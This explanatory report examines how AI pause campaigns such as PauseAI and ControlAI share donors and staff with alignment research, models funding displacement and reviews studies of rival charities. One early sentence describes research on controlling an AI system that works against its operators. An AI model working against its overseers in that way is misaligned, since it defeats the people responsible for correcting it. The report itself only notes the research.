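# Shared donors and workers behind AI pause advocacy and alignment research

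## The groups, the funders and the dispute

Pause advocacy means campaigning, lobbying or organising for a halt or slowdown in the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Many people in both camps worry that companies will build systems more capable than any human before anyone knows how to control them. The camps also share some donors, and workers move between them. This raises the question of whether the money and scientists that go to campaign groups would otherwise have gone to research.

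### Kinds of work

Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, does alignment research. Its staff design and test methods for keeping an AI system from doing damage even if the system is working against the people who run it.

Governance research is the study of laws, institutions and policies for AI, as distinct from campaigning for them. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does this work. Its members Scher, Abecassis and colleagues designed an international agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training and bars dangerous research. The agreement includes verification because the parties would not trust one another. It would halt dangerous advances, which pause campaigners also want, but the team works out what a treaty would have to contain rather than getting people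 to demand one.

Advocacy covers any work meant to change what the public, legislators or companies do about AI, whether or not it asks for a pause. The CAIS Action Fund, a sister body of the Center for AI Safety, lobbies for policies that "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and protect against threats to national security, neither of which is a call for a pause. Election spending is also advocacy. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that political action committees favouring AI safety (US bodies that raise money to spend on elections) have become a major funding force in the 2026 midterms. Total spending on "AI safety advocacy" can therefore be large while the pause groups stay small.

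PauseAI is the clearest example of pause advocacy. In its charter, it asks for a pause on the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards are in place, and says it does not want development to stop permanently.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) funds other charities and also campaigns under its own name. According to FLI's *Finances*, it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban, had reached 100,000 signatures by the month after FLI published it, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*.

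### The campaigners

PauseAI began in 2023 and has had a Dutch foundation behind it since February 2024. It is a federation of national groups made up mostly of volunteers. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes report organised groups in more than 15 countries and a protest of 300 people in London, which they call the largest on AI safety so far.

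PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI, but the shared name misleads people. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) names Holly Elmore as the founder and executive director of PauseAI US. On its fundraising page, PauseAI US said it was separate because its lobbying has to follow US law closely. An earlier PauseAI page listed it among the movement's national organisations, but the two fell out in 2026. The announcement *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* withdrew support from the American group's leadership and condemned attacks on people's character, which readers took to mean Elmore's public judgments of individuals. Donations to one group do not go to the other, but a commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* objected that the public will attribute whatever either does, good or bad, to both groups.

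ControlAI mainly tries to influence legislators, and it drafts bills, makes videos and runs campaigns. ControlAI's *About Us* lists Andrea Miotti as founder and chief executive. The group says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. It wants legislation that prohibits the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. ControlAI counts here as a pause advocacy group because a prohibition would halt that development.

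MIRI is the oldest of the four. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, and for most of its history it worked on the theory of alignment. Since 2024 it has put public communication and policy first. The groups often cooperate. When Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published their book on superintelligence in 2025, PauseAI announced that its British group and ControlAI would hold an unofficial launch party in London. PauseAI, ControlAI and FLI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026)*, as did trade unions and religious bodies.

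### The money behind them

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who was one of the founding engineers of Skype. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* credits him with helping to found and fund both FLI and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is the main public channel for his giving. It runs the S-process, in which recommenders score the applicants and funders divide money among them. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names only one Funder for the 2025 round, Tallinn, and the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* names him again.

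Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work by a wide margin. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures.

SFF, Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Coefficient Giving are closer to three sources of money than four, because SFF's grants are Tallinn's money. Anyone who lists "SFF" and "Tallinn" as two backers of a group has probably counted one donor twice. FLI has its own money, though Tallinn has given to it in the past. He has sat on its board since its founding and is one of five directors, with one vote in five on how the money is used. FLI says its largest donor "by far" is Vitalik Buterin, the programmer behind the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who has no part in its decisions.

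These three funding sources are themselves connected. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and in 2026 both put money into Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses the same S-process as SFF. Staff of the groups also take part in grantmaking, and Soares and Malo Bourgon, both of MIRI, were among SFF's recommenders in 2025.

Tallinn also funds research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names him, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as a backer of a fund of over $10 million for AI safety research. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* (2023), a Singapore government biography, lists him as a board member of the Center for AI Safety, whose sister fund lobbies without asking for a pause. His choices matter so much to the dispute because he is connected to nearly every kind of work described above.

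### Three rival claims

People who disagree about all this tend to hold one of three positions:

1. Advocacy takes from research. Donors who worry about AI have a limited amount to give, and few people are able and willing to do the work, so a campaign's budget and staff come out of what research would have had.

2. Research takes from advocacy. The pool is limited, but research is where the money and talent go by default, and campaigns live on what is left.

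3. Each enlarges the other. Campaigns bring in donors, recruits and government attention that research would never have attracted, and research gives campaigners something to show.

An alignment researcher who competes with a campaign group for the same grant has an obvious reason to believe that campaigning takes money from research, as does a grantmaker who thinks the political route is hopeless. Da Rui and Fournes report that it is "somewhat common" for people in AI safety to think that winning over the public is worth less than other work, or that nobody can build a movement strong enough to get an international pause, though they reject this pessimism themselves. But to show that research has lost anything, a critic of campaigning would also have to show that the money would otherwise have gone to research. Tallinn's 2026 SFF announcement also sets aside money for climate change and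 animal welfare, so a grant that a campaign fails to get may not go to a research group.

The campaigners are the most likely to make the second claim, and Elmore makes the strongest version of it. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, addressed to effective altruists (people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good), she writes that the only meaningful technical safety work will come after AI capabilities are paused, under outside regulators with real power. If she is right, money spent on that research before a pause achieves little. She also complains, in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, that many common sources of charitable funding exclude her group because it is political.

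da Rui and Fournes get to a similar place by another road. Their argument is that experts already brief politicians well, and that politicians do nothing because no voters press them. They cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them at a conference in Brussels and asked for more public support. One legislator's remark makes the mechanism believable. It doesn't tell a donor how strong the mechanism is, and what it really compares is campaigning with policy briefing, so someone choosing between PauseAI and Redwood Research learns rather little from it.

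The title of ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence) gives the funding ControlAI proposes and its own estimate of the chance of success. A separate analysis, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, compared ControlAI's recruitment of British lawmakers with eight other UK campaigns, including Friends of the Earth's Big Ask and the People's Pledge. It concluded that more money for this outreach is likely to be among the most cost-effective options for people who take the risk of extinction seriously. The comparison helps show how well ControlAI recruits, but the conclusion about cost-effectiveness also depends on a judgment about what a lawmaker's support is worth, which a comparison with other campaigns cannot supply.

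Several of the same campaigners also hold the third claim. da Rui and Fournes say that organisations in the field do different jobs that reinforce one another, and they borrow a scheme from Bill Moyer, a strategist of social movements. Moyer thought that a durable movement needs four roles filled at once: citizens who understand the problem, change agents who organise them, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force the issue from the margins. PauseAI casts itself as the change agent, with ControlAI and MIRI as reformers. The scheme is a fair argument that a protest group and a lobbying group help each other, but a weaker one for alignment research, because it treats scientists as credible voices who can persuade other citizens, whether or not their technical work succeeds.

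A campaigner offers better support for the link to research in the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, telling a researcher that the campaigners' meetings with politicians could not work without technical research to point to. As for whether campaigning helps research, ControlAI argues that public awareness leads countries to commit funding, diplomatic effort and capable people. But it wants those resources for preventing superintelligence, so alignment researchers might see little of them.

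The help also depends on goodwill. Shapira records in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?* that Elmore argues for sending employees of AI companies to jail, and a good deal of alignment research happens inside those companies. One commenter on the disendorsement of PauseAI US pointed out that a safety researcher at a company might write a paper that campaigners then take to politicians, but probably wouldn't do so for people who want to put that researcher on trial.

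The third claim is compatible with either the first or the second. For example, a hypothetical campaign could draw $1 million away from research this year and bring in new donors worth $3 million over the next five. The first claim would then be right about this year, and the third about the longer period. Much of the disagreement is about how large such amounts are and how long they take to arrive.

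If a donor gives PauseAI $100,000 that would otherwise have gone to Redwood Research, research loses $100,000, and the donor has to believe that campaigning does more good per dollar. If the money would otherwise have gone to an animal shelter, research loses nothing and the comparison with Redwood is irrelevant. Career choices are similar. When a researcher leaves to campaign, research loses some output, and how much depends on how good their replacement is. A volunteer who was never going to do research takes nothing away from it by writing to a legislator.

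### Why the labels are hard to apply

Testing any of these claims requires sorting grants and jobs into research and advocacy, but the organisations do not divide that way. Many grants are for general support, so the recipient decides how to spend them. One such grant can pay for a paper, a briefing and a rally.

Even PauseAI, the clearest case of pause advocacy, combines advocacy with research. PauseAI's *Legal Information* sets out a policy plan for 2026 that puts protests, volunteer training, social events, small grants and research on policy measures under one foundation with one budget. ControlAI's listed team includes a head of advocacy, a campaigns strategist and two policy researchers. FLI's accounts divide its spending by type of expense. "Personnel" and "contract and professional fees" came to about $11.5 million in 2025, but the accounts do not show how much of that went on research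 and how much on advocacy.

US tax status is public and legally defined, but it does not separate the groups that want a pause from those that don't. A 501(c)(3) organisation can take tax-deductible gifts but may lobby only within limits, while a 501(c)(4) may lobby freely but its donors get no deduction. PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3), although it describes lobbying as one of its two main fronts. ControlAI's American arm is a 501(c)(4), and so is the CAIS Action Fund, which promotes American leadership in AI and does not ask for a pause.

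The groups also disagree on what to call each other. Da Rui and Fournes class ControlAI and MIRI as policy organisations, a category they distinguish from their own. Under the definitions used here, ControlAI does pause advocacy because it campaigns for a ban, and MIRI does both governance research and advocacy. Moving MIRI alone from research to advocacy, or the reverse, would change the apparent balance between the two even if all funding stayed the same.

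## When spending on one kind of work reduces the other

Whether a grant to a pause campaign leaves research with less money in the end, or with more, depends on four quantities:

- n is the share of the advocacy grant that is new money, meaning giving that would not have reached any AI safety work without the advocacy in question.
- r is the share of the donor's next-best use of the money that is research.
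- g is the later giving to AI safety work that each advocacy dollar raises.
- s is the share of that later giving that goes to research.

Displacement, the research money lost for each advocacy dollar, is (1 − n)r. The campaign later returns gs to research, so the net effect per dollar is:

gs − (1 − n)r

### A worked example

In an invented example, a campaign group receives $1 million. Half of it is new money (n = 0.5), and the other $500,000 would have gone to AI safety work anyway. Research would have received 60% of that $500,000 (r = 0.6), so it loses $300,000. Over the next few years, the campaign raises $2 for every dollar it received (g = 2), or $2 million. A fifth of that goes to research (s = 0.2), which gives research $400,000 and leaves it $100,000 ahead.

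If the same $1 million comes instead from a foundation that fixed its AI safety budget at the start of the year, none of it is new money, so n falls to 0 and research loses $600,000. The campaign does the same work and still brings research $400,000, so research loses $200,000 overall.

Smaller changes are enough to eliminate the gain in the original example. If one quantity changes and the others stay the same, research just breaks even when n is a third, r is 80%, g is 1.5 or s is 15%. Any real estimate of these quantities is likely to have a margin of error larger than these changes.

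Research also loses the $300,000 before it gains the $400,000. If the delay is five years, the gain and the loss are equal in value when a dollar of research loses about 6% of its value with each year of waiting. Someone who expects superhuman AI within five years would discount far more steeply, and might treat the $400,000 as nearly worthless.

Displacement can never exceed one dollar per dollar spent, but g has no upper limit, so it is easy to defend almost any campaign by assuming a large g. Donors should therefore demand the most evidence for g. It should include only giving that would not have happened anyway, and it can be negative if a campaign puts donors off the whole field.

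A funder's accounts can also give the wrong value for r, because r depends on where the particular grant would otherwise go. A funder that spends 60% of its money on research does not necessarily have an r of 0.6. If PauseAI loses a grant and the funder gives the money to ControlAI, r is 0 and research gains nothing. If the funder rarely backs campaigns, its next choice is probably a research project and r is close to 1.

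The same reasoning applies to the claim that research deprives advocacy of money. A research grant reduces advocacy funding only by the amount the donor would otherwise have given to advocacy. If the funders that Elmore criticises exclude political groups on principle, their research grants take nothing from PauseAI US. Her complaint may still be justified, but it is about the funders' rules, and cutting their research budgets wouldn't help her.

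The formula covers only one donor. If a research group loses a grant and another funder makes up the shortfall, that second funder has less money for whatever it would otherwise have funded, which may not be research.

### When people move

When a researcher leaves to campaign, research loses the part of their output that a successor doesn't replace. This loss is offset if their campaigning brings in researchers who would not have come otherwise.

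In a hypothetical case, a researcher leaves to campaign for an AI pause, and her successor produces 70% as much research as she did. If her campaigning brings in one extra researcher who is half as productive as she was, the two together produce 120% of her former output. If the successor produced only 40% as much, the total would be 90%.

How fully a team can replace someone who leaves depends on how the best available applicant compares with that person. A large team that turns away dozens of good candidates can probably fill a junior post with little loss. A researcher who leads a team or started a line of work is harder to replace, and none of their work is replaced while the post is empty.

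An employer can also fully replace a departing worker even when the field does not. Suppose Redwood Research fills a vacancy by hiring from another alignment group. Redwood has lost little, but the other group now has a vacancy, which it may fill from a third group. The chain ends when a group hires someone who was not doing alignment research before, or when a post stays empty. The loss to research is the difference in output between the person who left the field and the person who entered it, plus any work left undone while posts were vacant.

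When a researcher leaves for an advocacy group, the employer still has the money for their salary and can hire a successor. A grant to an advocacy group may take money from research, but it leaves the researchers where they are. Both can happen at once when a campaign group uses a grant to hire a researcher. Adding the two losses together would often count the same research twice, because a team that has lost a scientist and the money for one salary has lost one scientist's work.

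### Which resource is short

How much a lost dollar or a lost worker matters depends on what is holding research back.

If alignment research is short of money, good projects go unfunded and good applicants go unhired. Research then loses roughly a dollar's worth of work for each dollar that moves to advocacy. When a researcher leaves for advocacy, research loses much less than that person's work, because the salary can go to one of the applicants it couldn't afford to hire.

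If research is short of able staff, a group may have money it can't usefully spend. Moving a dollar to advocacy then does research little harm, at least until the groups grow. Losing an able worker does more harm, because no one of similar ability is waiting to take over. Money and workers are unlikely to both be irreplaceable for the same jobs at the same time, though people who argue about displacement in general terms sometimes treat every dollar and every worker that way.

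Grantmakers' time can limit how much work gets funded even when money and talent are plentiful. A grantmaker has to read an application, talk to the applicant and check references, and this work does not shrink in proportion to the grant. Suppose a $50,000 grant to a volunteer group and a $1 million grant to a research team each take 20 hours to assess. If the grantmaker has only 20 hours left this year, spending them on the small grant delays the large one. The displacement formula would give a loss to research of $50,000 or less, even though $1 million of work is delayed. However, a campaign that an individual donor funds on impulse uses none of a professional grantmaker's time.

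### What economists have found about rival charities

Economists have studied for decades whether giving to one charity reduces giving to others. They usually measure whether total charitable giving rises, so they count a gift diverted from an art museum to disaster relief as displacement. The formula above counts a gift diverted from an art museum to PauseAI as new money, because the museum does no AI safety work. The rise in total giving therefore understates n, unless the diverted gifts come mostly from charities doing closely related work.

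In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) used tornadoes, which strike unpredictably and create a sudden need, to test whether people have a set amount to give. They matched US tax records of charitable deductions for about 27,000 ZIP codes from 2002 to 2017 with the 327 tornadoes that killed someone in those years. They looked mainly at places in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, where people heard about the damage but did not suffer it. Then they compared giving in years with and without deadly tornadoes, allowing for local trends and incomes.

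Each death raised total donations from these places by about $2.2 million, so people were not simply moving money between charities. Charities near the tornado received about $740,000 more per death, and charities near the donors showed no significant loss.

The estimates are imprecise. The $2.2 million figure has a standard error of $1.09 million, so the plausible range runs from just above zero to more than $4 million. The result rules out complete displacement but not partial displacement. In an earlier version, Deryugina and Marx rejected any displacement above 16%, but in the conclusion of the accepted version they make only the weaker claim.

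*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) uses data that show where each donation went and on what day. The data come from the Charities Aid Foundation, a British charity that runs accounts from which people can give to any registered charity. They cover more than 100,000 donors and 80,000 charities between 2009 and 2014. In that time the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money jointly for thirteen large aid charities, launched six national appeals.

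In the first five weeks after an appeal, weekly giving to the committee and its members was almost five times its normal level. Donations to other charities rose too, by 10%, but then fell below normal for several weeks, leaving no net change over the full 20 weeks. Total giving rose by almost 7%. If the appeals had taken all their money from other charities, those charities would have lost 4.5%, and the data rule out a loss that large. The version Scharf and colleagues published in 2022 shows the same overall pattern.

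Researchers who stopped after five weeks would have concluded that appeals increase donations to all charities, when donors had just brought forward gifts they were going to make anyway. An AI campaign could likewise lead donors to give to research groups earlier than planned. We could therefore learn little about g from a good month of donations to these groups after a protest unless someone also checked the following months.

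The reason for the early rise is unsettled. Appeals may remind people of charity in general. The 2017 paper rejects this explanation because only people who gave to the disaster increased their giving elsewhere. But Smith herself suggests it in the American Economic Association's 2022 interview, *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question*.

The averages also hide a 5% fall in donations to health charities over the 20 weeks. Scharf and colleagues explain how some charities can lose donations while others don't, using a model in which donors get satisfaction from giving and an appeal lowers the price of that satisfaction. The lower price raises total giving by an amount that depends on how strongly donors respond to the price (the elasticity γ). It also shifts giving towards the charity that made the appeal, by an amount that depends on how readily donors accept satisfaction from one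 charity in place of another (the elasticity σ). In the single-period version of the model, the other charity loses money only if σ is greater than the absolute value of γ. So two charities can both receive more even if donors see them as substitutes, because the rise in total giving can outweigh the shift between them.

For AI safety, this suggests that donations to campaigning and research will displace each other most among donors who see both as responses to the same worry. Someone who gives to PauseAI out of fear of extinction may feel they have done their duty and not give to a research group, while someone who gives because a friend is marching probably wasn't considering a research group anyway.

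Adena and Hager (2024), in *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, found signs of this kind of rivalry between similar charities. They randomly chose about two thirds of 7,686 German postal codes to receive Facebook video advertisements for Save the Children over two weeks in November 2017. They counted all donations to the charity by postal code until the end of the year, including those from people who saw the video and gave later by another route. Save the Children gained about €18 a day per million inhabitants, on a base of €129, and received €1.45 in donations for each euro it spent.

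An alliance of 23 charities doing similar work lost between €25 and €59 a day per million inhabitants over the same period, depending on the method. On a large German donation platform, donations to children's projects fell relative to those for other projects during the campaign, though the difference was no longer statistically significant by the end of the year. If these estimates are right, the rivals lost more than Save the Children gained. Adena and Hager suggest that the campaign may have displaced the rivals' advertisements on Facebook, in which case the charities would have been competing for attention as well as money. But the ranges are very wide, and only the larger of the two estimates for the alliance is statistically significant at even the lenient 10% level. The results support the conclusion that similar charities can take donations from one another, but they are too uncertain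 to provide a reliable rate.

Two more studies point towards displacement. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues (2024), in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, combined American Red Cross records with federal data on political donations in two natural experiments, and concluded that the two kinds of giving substitute for each other. This is relevant to the AI safety groups that raise money for elections, and perhaps to lobbying groups. Scharf, Perroni and colleagues, in *Does Online Salience Predict Charitable Giving?*, studied donations by text message and found that when people search online for one charity's cause, that charity gains donations and charities with different goals lose them. People who give by text are probably acting on impulse, so the finding may apply less to considered donations.

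In *The Altruism Budget*, Gee and Meer (2019) reviewed the research on whether people have a fixed amount to give and called it "decidedly mixed". They were more confident that giving now does not reduce later giving than they were about how it affects gifts to other charities at the same time. Later studies have not resolved the disagreement. For ordinary donors, it seems wrong to assume either that every dollar given to one cause is taken from another or that causes never compete.

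Asking donors directly is a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. Deryugina and Marx cite a survey in which nearly 80% of US households said their disaster giving had not affected their other giving, but warn that people may not like to admit to cutting back. The same caution applies when a donor tells PauseAI that a gift is "on top of" what they give to research.

### Why a few foundations may behave differently

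A household that gives to tornado victims can increase its total charitable giving by spending less on a holiday or saving less that month, but a foundation that has set its grants budget for the year can't increase its total. If that budget is for AI safety alone, every dollar for a campaign comes out of other AI safety work, so n is 0 for that year and displacement equals r.

The model from *Lift and Shift* leads to the same conclusion. When total giving cannot rise, the other charity loses donations whenever σ is above 1, a condition easily met by a funder that compares applicants side by side. SFF's recommenders do roughly that when they score groups in a single round, whereas someone watching a televised appeal does not rank the alternatives before giving.

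Which work a grant displaces depends partly on what the budget covers. If a foundation funds AI, climate change and animal welfare from a single budget, a grant to a pause campaign might reduce its spending on animal welfare. If it divides the budget by cause before looking at applications, applicants working on AI compete only with one another. Two foundations with equal total budgets can therefore have quite different values of n.

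The household studies contain little about donors on this scale. The tornado study measured itemised deductions, which only about 30% of US households claim, though those households account for about 84% of individual donations. The data lean towards the well-off but do not isolate the very rich. Deryugina told the University of Illinois News Bureau that she and Marx would have liked to divide the results by income but did not have the data. Just over half of the British account holders are in the top tenth of UK donors, and the average account holder gave £1,478 a year. A foundation that gives away tens of millions has staff, a strategy and a board, and might respond quite differently.

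Averages are also less useful when there are few donors. Some people cut their other giving after a tornado and others do not, but across thousands of ZIP codes the mean is a fair guide to the next tornado. This field has three main sources of money, so one person's decision can change n for all of it. Finding out what a particular funder did the last time it turned down a campaign group would be more informative than applying a rate from the general literature.

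The events also differ, since a tornado creates an unbudgeted need that fades within months, while a campaign for an AI pause may run for years. The nearest comparison in Scharf and colleagues is their analysis of two annual British telethons, which raise money for continuing problems such as child poverty. The telethons also increased total giving, and donations to other charities did not fall afterwards. That is mildly encouraging for campaigners, but the telethons' donors were still households deciding how much to spend.

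A foundation can still change its annual budget, and a billionaire who gives away a small part of a fortune each year could afford to double the amount. If a campaign persuades such a donor to raise next year's budget, the increase belongs in g, and it could easily outweigh what research lost this year. In a hypothetical case, a foundation with a $50 million AI safety budget gives $5 million to campaigners instead of to research. If their work convinces the founder to add $10 million the next year and half of that goes to research, the research budget recovers its $5 million after a year's delay.

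The founder may be spending the same fortune sooner, though. A donor who plans to give away a fixed sum over a lifetime and adds $10 million next year will have that $10 million, and whatever it would have earned, less to give later. *Lift and Shift* found the same kind of shift in timing over a few weeks. A 20-week study could not detect one that takes place over decades. Whether the shift harms research depends on when the money would be most useful. People who expect the critical period to come soon should welcome the earlier spending, even if the lifetime total never changes.

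## What pause groups receive, and advocacy's share of the money

The pause groups whose income is known receive little money, which limits how much research funding they can have displaced. PauseAI, the best documented of them, received about €715,000 from 2023 to December 2025, according to a summary of the donor list on its website. FLI gave €422,961 of that in 2025, or 59% of the total. The other €292,000 or so came from other donors, including small sums from SFF and from Lightspeed Grants, a fast-grants programme.

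The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did limited fundraising in 2025 and covered the rest of its spending from existing funds. PauseAI's largest gift, which came from FLI, was therefore probably money already available for AI work. Much of it may have come from Buterin, FLI's largest donor. Whether PauseAI's income reduced funding for research therefore depends mostly on what FLI would have funded instead.

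### Two figures for PauseAI

In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI had operated on less than $600,000 since 2023, which looks inconsistent with the donor list. The €715,000 on the list is worth roughly $790,000 to $840,000 at exchange rates between $1.10 and $1.17 to the euro, and the list stops half a year before they wrote.

Most likely, the larger figure is what PauseAI received and the smaller one is what it had spent. They also said that PauseAI had enough money for another four months. Its stated survival budget is $300,000 a year, so four months would cost $100,000, which explains about half the gap. If the current team costs more than the survival budget, the unspent balance would be larger and explain more of the gap. Some of the rest could be grants that FLI had promised but not yet paid, or money that PauseAI passed on to national groups and left out of its own total.

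The accounts of PauseAI's Dutch foundation should settle most of this. PauseAI says the first set covers 13 February 2024 to 31 December 2025, and that an annual report is due within six months after that. The accounts will not cover 2023, because the foundation didn't exist then. The higher figure is safer as an upper limit on lost research, because it is less likely to understate the loss.

Neither figure includes in-kind support. An older PauseAI roadmap lists a Google advertising grant of $10,000 a month, which would be worth $120,000 a year at face value, a large sum for an organisation of its size. Google offers this credit to many kinds of non-profits, so PauseAI's grant did not reduce the support available to alignment researchers. The figures also exclude unpaid work, and PauseAI has relied on volunteers for most of its existence.

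The "PauseAI" total does not cover the whole movement either. PauseAI France has its own paid staff and more than a hundred paying members. PauseAI UK raises money separately, and reported in its appeal that it had enough for about three months at minimal spending. But adding the national groups' budgets to the foundation's would count some money twice, because PauseAI says it spends some of its donations on national and local chapters, as well as on small project grants and volunteer stipends.

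### The 2026 appeal

Da Rui and Fournes set out what PauseAI would do at three levels of funding:

- $300,000 a year would keep the executive team employed and pay for two training conferences a year at their present size.
- About $1 million a year would add directors of operations, policy and fundraising and two regional organisers, with seed money for new national groups and a push into Asia.
- About $3.5 million a year would pay for five regional organisers, public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the EU, a content team and PauseAI's first paid campaigns. Support for chapters would grow roughly tenfold.

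Fournes says he is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would build a large and effective movement in under two years. PauseAI had been spending an average of about $200,000 a year, so this would mean about $2 million a year, which is between the second and third levels. He acknowledges that whether the movement would then reduce the risk is a separate question.

The older roadmap dates from when PauseAI had around €90,000 in the bank, and it planned for four funding scenarios: no new money, €200,000, €600,000, and €1.2 million or more. Almost everyone worked unpaid, so PauseAI expected to keep going, and even hire an organising director, without further funding. Its paid executive team probably makes it more capable, but it could now lose the staff it has just recruited during a gap between grants that a volunteer network could have waited out. Da Rui and Fournes want a fundraising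 director so that PauseAI is never again "one grant away from closing".

They warned that the money would run out in October 2026. In late November, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, still described grassroots groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, and wrote that more money would be useful within weeks rather than months. Gates is not a neutral judge, having founded a grassroots group, Humans in Control. The remark is also about grassroots groups in general, so we can't tell from it how PauseAI's appeal ended. The amount needed was small by the field's standards. A gift the size of FLI's in 2025, around $480,000, would cover the survival budget for about a year and a half.

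### PauseAI US and ControlAI

FLI also funds the American group, PauseAI US. The grant page, published in May 2026, lists $200,000 to raise public awareness and build community engagement, with Elmore as the lead. Before incorporating the group, Elmore worked as an individual organiser. She was able to leave her job because donors from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, gave her between about $400 and $10,000 each. These donors did not need a tax deduction. Elmore also received a Lightspeed grant in her own name.

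The early donors might otherwise have given to a malaria charity, whereas FLI already worked on AI. We can't work out the group's annual budget from these gifts. That figure would have to come from the returns that a 501(c)(3) files with the IRS.

The lack of an income figure for ControlAI is a larger gap. ControlAI briefs lawmakers in four countries and employs specialists in campaigns and policy, so it probably spends well over what PauseAI does. The $50 million a year in its proposal is what it would like to spend. Its American arm is a 501(c)(4), a type of organization that does not have to disclose its individual donors, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out about another group. Any total for "pause advocacy" that leaves out ControlAI could be too low by a large factor, so the calculations below treat it separately.

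### How much AI safety receives in all

Nobody has an audited total for AI safety funding. Funders publish only some of their grants, define AI safety differently, and pass money to one another. One widely quoted guess for 2025 is $800 million, with a range of $400 million to $2 billion.

The $800 million guess looks high compared with what funders report. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed over $60 million to AI work in 2025. SFF typically gives $30 million to $40 million a year. FLI gave $26.7 million to other charities, and Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, gave at most about $33 million, judging by its later growth. These add up to around $160 million, so Coefficient Giving and all the smaller sources would have had to supply another $640 million. Coefficient gave about $1 billion in 2025 across about a dozen causes, including AI safety. The $800 million total could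 still be right if it includes research inside companies or government money, but for philanthropy alone, a total nearer $400 million is more plausible. The shares below are calculated using both totals.

Funding has grown sharply in 2026. According to a July digest of the main funders, Coefficient was more than doubling its AI safety giving and Macroscopic was more than tripling its own, to as much as $100 million. Longview's running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, so it directed $177 million in about six months, nearly three times its total for all of 2025. Macroscopic and Longview, together with SFF's planned $20 million to $40 million and about $20 million from the first round of Lightcone Commons, account for more than $300 million, excluding Coefficient, although some of this money may be counted twice. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that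 owns a large stake in OpenAI, has also made $130 million in grants and plans $1 billion for 2026. That includes life sciences and economic projects, and it is unclear how much of it would count as AI safety.

Donations to the field fund more than campaigning, though critics sometimes present the total as though campaigners received all of it. Fortune (2025) reports a claim by David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, that public distrust of AI is manufactured. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or even moratoriums, and who traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin. She puts these donors' combined giving at more than $1 billion. That sum is for efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk, so it includes money for laboratories, university fellowships and think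 tanks as well as campaigners. It supports the claim that a small circle of donors pays for much of the field, but it doesn't show how much they spend on campaigning.

### The estimate that under 3% goes to advocacy

People who think advocacy is underfunded often cite a 2025 estimate that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. The estimate comes from a former employee of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied for strong AI safety laws until its funding ran out.

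The author began the estimate by looking through major funders' public grant lists. Less than 2% appeared to go to direct advocacy, though the author had not done the full calculation. The lists leave out individual donors and some funders' political grants, so the author adjusted the figure upwards, with 90% confidence that the true share lay between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the funding gave a range of 1% to 10%, with a best guess of 2.5%. Multiplying 2.5% by $800 million gives $20 million a year.

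The headline figure of "under 3%" is much firmer than the reasoning behind it justifies. Advocacy would receive $4 million a year at 1% of the lowest total, and $300 million at 15% of the highest. The author was open about the uncertainty, but had also just lost a job in advocacy and was urging readers to donate to it. That is no reason to reject the estimate, but people often repeat it as a measurement when it is a best guess with a wide margin of error.

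The 3% figure also covers only direct lobbying, chiefly by 501(c)(4) groups, and its author says that a broader definition would give a higher and messier number. Several of the lobbying groups that the author recommends to donors, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation and the CAIS Action Fund, do not ask for a pause. PauseAI is a Dutch foundation and PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3), so a count limited to 501(c)(4) groups would miss both. The 3% is therefore a poor estimate of pause advocacy's share, which could be far lower, or conceivably higher if ControlAI is large.

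The table shows how much advocacy's share of the money depends on how advocacy is defined. It starts from $20 million out of $800 million, then adds other kinds of advocacy one at a time to both the advocacy figure and the total.

| What counts as advocacy | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lobbying (best guess) | $20.0 million | 2.5% |
| Also FLI's media and outreach | $25.8 million | 3.2% |
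| Also FLI's staff costs and professional fees | $37.3 million | 4.6% |
| Also the known money of Public First Action | $62.8 million | 7.5% |

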